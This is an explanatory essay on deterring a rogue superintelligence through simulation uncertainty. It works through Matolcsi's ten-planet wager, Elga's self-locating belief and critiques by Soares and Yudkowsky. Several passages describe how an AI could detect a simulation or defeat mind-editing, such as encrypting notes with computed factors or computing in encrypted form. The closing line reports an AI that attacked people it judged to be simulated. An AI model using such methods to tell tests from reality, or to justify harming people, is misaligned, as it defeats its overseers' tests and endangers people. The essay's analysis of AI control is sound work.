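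In Nelson's formal version, Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide which of them will build an AI. Alice would build a friendly one, while Bob would accidentally build one that cares only about its own reward. Alice promises that if she wins, her AI will put a copy of Bob's in a simulation that looks exactly like the world in which Bob won. Bob's AI gets a reward of 1 if it takes over the real world, 0.999 if it spares the people, and 0 if it tries to take over the simulation. If it assigns probability *p* to being in the simulation, its expected reward from attempting a takeover is 1 − *p*, so sparing the people is better whenever *p* is above 0.001.

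Bob's AI halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it, so it would still spare people if the simulation took nearly ten more bits to describe than reality. But the design Nelson analysed also assumes it will get no reward in any situation too complicated for it to compute. It would therefore ignore simulators much more powerful than itself, who are the ones most able to fool it.

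In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of control "anthropic capture". The AI thinks it might be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* builds on Nelson's proposal. It suggests that the AI is probably inside several layers of simulation designed to test its kindness to humans, and that it can't know how many layers there are.

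The most detailed proposal is David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Matolcsi agrees with Soares that people with today's technology couldn't fool a superintelligence. In this proposal, the simulators are our distant descendants, in a future where humanity built a superintelligence that shares human values and then settled a large part of the universe. They simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. Each simulated AI is just clever enough to take over its world but hasn't had time to build a Jupiter-sized successor.

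The simulators watch what each AI does after it takes over. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, then alter its own code so that it will never harm the humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever or well informed enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing for a simulation first, the best it can expect is a computer to run on. Forbidden tests include colonising space and running computations meant to overload the computer that hosts the simulation.

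An AI in the real world would have seen exactly the same things as a simulated one, so it would face the same choice. If it complied, it could still conquer the rest of the universe. It would gradually become convinced that everything was real, but by then it would have made itself unable to harm the people on Earth.

If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, Matolcsi would use real planets, where life would evolve and build AI under a sky of fake stars while tiny robots monitored it. This would avoid nearly all the difficulties Yudkowsky and Soares raise, because the planet's computers, trade and physics would be real. Only the sky would be fake, and the AI would have to commit itself before it could travel far enough to check it. Each test would require a planet instead of a large amount of computation, which would greatly limit how many tests the simulators could run.

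### Editing the observer's mind

In 1641, René Descartes imagined a deceiver so powerful that he might go wrong even when he added two and three or counted the sides of a square. Most simulations fake only the observer's surroundings and leave its reasoning alone. In such a simulation, an AI can check two proposed factors of a number by multiplying them. If the product matches the number, the AI knows that the factors are right, whatever else the host has faked. But a host that can edit the AI's mind can falsify the multiplication or insert a memory of having done it.

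Bostrom distinguishes the simulation argument from Descartes's argument about a deceiver. The possibility of a deceiver shows only that we can't be completely certain of anything, and a few deceived brains somewhere in the universe would give us no serious reason to doubt our surroundings. Bostrom argues from evidence about what computers can do. An AI that seriously doubted its arithmetic couldn't rely on Bostrom's argument, because it would have no reason to trust its estimate of how many simulations exist.

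A host might not have to edit an AI's mind to hide every mistake in the simulation. It could instead weaken the AI's general ability to notice contradictions, as dreaming weakens it in people. But dreamers think poorly, and an AI that overlooked contradictions would probably be bad at science and planning too. Its behavior would then be a poor guide for simulators who want to know how an unimpaired superintelligence behaves.

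The alternative is to edit individual thoughts, and Soares describes how an AI could make that very hard. It would factor a large number using the computers that supposedly exist, then use the factors in many other thoughts and actions, so that wrong factors would cause errors in many places. For example, the AI could encrypt its notes so that only the true factors would unlock them. If the host had merely made the AI believe it had found the factors, the notes would come out as gibberish. The host would then have to replace the gibberish with the original notes and keep everything the AI did with them consistent.

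If the AI uses the factors in ten thoughts, each of these affects ten more, and so on, the host has a million thoughts to manage after six rounds. Suppose that it makes a noticeable mistake in one edit out of a million. Its chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

A host that can rewind the simulation would need fewer than three attempts on average, so rewinding is a strong answer to Soares's defence. But the host might not recognise a failed attempt, because a superintelligence could express a suspicion in concepts its developers have never come across, or never state it.

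Soares accepts that such editing is possible in principle, but argues that it requires mastery of the AI's mind. As the AI learns and combines ideas, the host has to keep finding new thoughts that might reveal the truth. The plan also depends on the AI knowing that people have tampered with its mind, since otherwise it would have no reason to doubt what it sees in the real world. That knowledge would give the AI every reason to protect itself. Soares concludes that developers who could keep the AI fooled despite this would understand minds well enough to build one they didn't need to deceive.

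Soares also expects the developers to lose if the AI ever learns to think in encrypted form, by computing on data without decrypting it. This would work well for an AI on separate hardware. But if the AI runs on the host, the host's memory contains the whole key from the moment the AI creates it. Encryption would then protect the AI only if the simulators didn't realise what it was doing.

Soares's reasoning is convincing for human developers but doesn't apply to Matolcsi's simulators, who already know how to build a superintelligence that shares their values. They run simulations to influence what similar AIs do in worlds where humanity failed, not to find out whether an AI is safe. Matolcsi suggests making simulated AIs believe that humanity had almost no chance of success, so that a real AI that reached the same conclusion couldn't trust that conclusion. Matolcsi has ethical doubts about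 this, and it would also give the AI reason to distrust the calculations that favour sparing people.

### Uncertain without being fooled

An AI can be uncertain whether it is in a simulation without being fooled about anything. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagines Dr. Evil on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. An organisation that never lies sends him a message saying that it has created an exact duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate surrenders, the organisation will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil sees nothing wrong with his surroundings and believes nothing false about the world, but Elga argues that he should think it equally likely that he is the original or the duplicate.

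To support this, Elga describes a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They make the duplicate whichever way it lands. When Al wakes, he could be in any of four situations: heads and original (HO), heads and duplicate (HD), tails and original (TO), or tails and duplicate (TD). He should still give heads a probability of 10%. Learning that he is the original wouldn't change this, so

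HO / (HO + TO) = 10%.

Elga argues that learning he is in either HO or TD wouldn't change it either, so

HO / (HO + TD) = 10%.

Both equations can hold only if TO equals TD. Tails has a probability of 90%, so TO and TD are 45% each. The first equation then makes HO 5%, which leaves 5% for HD. Al is therefore just as likely to be the duplicate as the original.

The second equation is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a case in which the researchers wake only the original after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Somebody wakes up either way, so waking should give Al no evidence about the coin. Critics object that this is true only if he already considers the two identities equally likely. *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson, 2005) objects more broadly that such principles confuse uncertainty with risk. Having no idea which of two people you are is different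 from knowing that the odds are even. Bostrom defends counting on the grounds that if nearly everyone in your position is in a simulation and all of you guess that you aren't, nearly all of you will be wrong.

Elga's principle covers only copies that actually exist. He calls it absurd to give equal probability to being yourself and to being a brain in a vat in some merely possible world. An AI therefore can't count simulations that humanity only might have run. It can count simulations that civilisations like ours actually run elsewhere in the universe, or in other branches of the world if quantum events split it.

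Suppose that a fraction *s* of such civilisations succeed, and each of these simulates *n* rogue AIs. The remaining civilisations each produce one real rogue AI. The simulated share of all rogue AIs is then

*sn* / (*sn* + 1 − *s*).

If 1% of civilisations succeed and each successful one runs 1,000 simulations, 91% of rogue AIs are simulated. If only one civilisation in a million succeeds, the share falls to 0.1%.

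Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence might wonder about simulators beyond the physics it can see, but they say this would have little to do with whether its developers had first put it through a series of smaller simulations. So they disagree with Matolcsi mainly about how seriously a superintelligence would take the simulators it can't rule out and what it would expect them to want, not about whether human developers could fool it.

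### Ten planets against one

Matolcsi presents the AI's choice as a wager. Take an AI that wants as many planets as possible, perhaps to turn them into paperclips. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet in the real world but gains ten if it is in a simulation. With a probability *p* of being in a simulation, the average gain from sparing humanity is

10*p* − (1 − *p*) planets.

This is positive when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that considered both possibilities equally likely would gain 4.5 planets on average, while one that put the chance of a simulation at 5% would lose about half a planet.

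If an AI gives up *C* planets by sparing humanity and the reward is *R* planets, the threshold is *C*/(*C* + *R*), so the result depends heavily on *C*. Matolcsi accepts that *C* may be much more than one. An AI that didn't care about people could use the whole Earth as a factory and start expanding into space sooner. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. If those contain 300 billion planets, an offer of ten planets is far too small. But three galaxies are only about one five-billionth of everything within reach, so a successful civilisation could offer more than that.

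The number of simulations matters less than it seems. Consider an AI that chooses one policy for itself and all its copies, and wants the largest total number of planets. If the policy is to spare humanity, the AI loses one planet in every civilisation that fails and gains *n* × *R* planets in every one that succeeds. The policy pays off when

*n* × *R* > (1 − *s*)/*s*.

With a 1% success rate, each successful civilisation must hand over more than 99 planets in total, whether it runs ten simulations or a thousand. Matolcsi agrees that only the total matters for such an AI, but recommends running many simulations in case the AI thinks mainly about its chance of being in a simulation.

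Soares suspects the success rate is extremely low. If humanity needed 75 lucky quantum events in a row, each with even odds, successful civilisations would have to give up about 4 × 10²² planets for every planet saved. Soares argues that they would struggle to get back even one star by trading everything they owned. Matolcsi replies that the AI should count every civilisation roughly similar to ours, including those that began to differ from us 200 years ago, and doubts that success is that rare among them.

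An AI that only wants to survive would be easier to persuade. Matolcsi proposes guaranteeing its survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human values. It would have a 50% chance of surviving if it only spared people, and at most a 25% chance if it did neither. If the AI thought it was equally likely to be in a simulation or in the real world, it would expect at most a 62.5% chance of surviving if it did neither, even if it were certain to survive in the real world.

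Even an AI that accepted the wager might kill a great many people while taking over. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for each death, but losing a few planets would matter little to an AI racing a rival for the whole universe.

### Why these simulators, and why this reward?

Yudkowsky and Soares object that simulators have no particular reason to care how an AI treats humans. The AI might just as well worry about an alien who would be upset if it didn't kill the humans. They compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which a person believes in God for a possible infinite reward but ignores other possible gods who might reward something else.

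Rewards from simulators who want opposite things cancel out. Suppose the AI gives a 20% chance to simulators who would reward it with ten planets for sparing humanity, and 15% to simulators who would give it ten for killing everyone. Sparing people gains 0.5 planets on average from the simulations and loses 0.65 in the real world, so the AI should refuse. If the second group's chance is 10%, sparing people comes out 0.3 planets ahead. Matolcsi's argument therefore works only if friendly simulators are clearly more likely than hostile ones, but it doesn't need to rule out the hostile ones. Matolcsi argues that humanity's descendants have an obvious reason to simulate Earth at this point in its history, and wrote the article partly so that a future AI would read it as evidence that some people intend to do so.

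Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Our Reality*, argue that our world is probably a simulation run by a "paperclip maximizer", meaning an AI that gathers resources for some goal we wouldn't share. In their account, the AI expects to meet other superintelligences in space, so it simulates many species that are about to build one to learn what kinds they tend to build. To save computation, it makes up most details of the cosmos and human history, and many of the simulated people may not be conscious. They argue that this would explain why we live so close to the creation of superintelligence and why we have met no aliens.

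Such simulators want to see what happens without interference, so they have no reason to reward kindness. But they don't obviously weaken Matolcsi's wager, because a simulation that rewards nothing the AI does changes the AI's estimate of where it is but not which choice is better. Miller and Turchin also predict that the simulation will end once humans lose control to a superintelligence, because simulating one would take a lot of computation and might be dangerous. A superintelligence that was still running after a takeover would therefore have good evidence that it wasn't in this kind of simulation.

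Their case for this is weak in places. They count both the world's complexity and the simplicity of its laws as evidence for their theory, but admit that these two points conflict. They also acknowledge that they might be wrong, for example because the simulator might find it easier to estimate directly what kinds of superintelligence evolved species build, or because all superintelligences might be predictable to one another. A commenter adds that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule, and that a much cruder model without any conscious beings might be enough to predict roughly what kind of AI humans would build.

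A superintelligence might never need such a simulation. Simulators clever enough to keep another superintelligence unsure whether it is in a simulation might be able to learn what they wanted from its code without running it. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can predict the behaviour of every possible program, but simulators don't need one, because they can study a particular program or design one whose behaviour they can prove in advance. Still, nobody has shown that predicting a mind is always easier than simulating its surroundings. Matolcsi thinks there is about a 50% chance that humanity's descendants would have to run simulations to find out what rogue AIs tend to want and which of them spare people.

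One of Matolcsi's commenters suggests that a rogue AI that had already taken over might also simulate its younger self, to make human-run simulations a smaller share of the total. The commenter adds that the AI could probably run more simulations than humanity could. But if its simulations offer the copies no reward, they don't affect the calculation, just as Miller and Turchin's don't. If they reward the copies for taking over, an AI that wants paperclips gains nothing, because the copies would use the planets it gives them to make the same paperclips it would have made itself.

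The promise may be the weakest part of the proposal. Nelson's revised list of problems, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), includes the possibility that survivors will no longer want to keep it, since they will already be safe and will gain nothing by saving people in another world. Several commenters told Matolcsi that nobody can bind their future self. Matolcsi compares the promise to one made by a child who solemnly vows to spend a hundred-millionth of any future fortune on action figures, and thinks the adult would usually do it. If the AI gives even odds that the simulators will keep their promise, the expected reward falls to five planets, and the AI should accept only if the probability that it is in a simulation is above 1/6.

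Nelson's list also includes AIs that nobody could deter. Some might refuse on principle to respond to anything that looked like coercion. Matolcsi tries to avoid coercion by making sure that even AIs that refuse are glad to have existed. Others might ignore the possibility of a simulation, as nearly all people do, and Nelson suggests that other powerful minds may ignore it for the same reasons. An AI could also take the possibility seriously and draw the opposite conclusion from the one Matolcsi wants. When Claude Mythos 5 decided that the people it was attacking were simulated, it treated this as a reason to continue.
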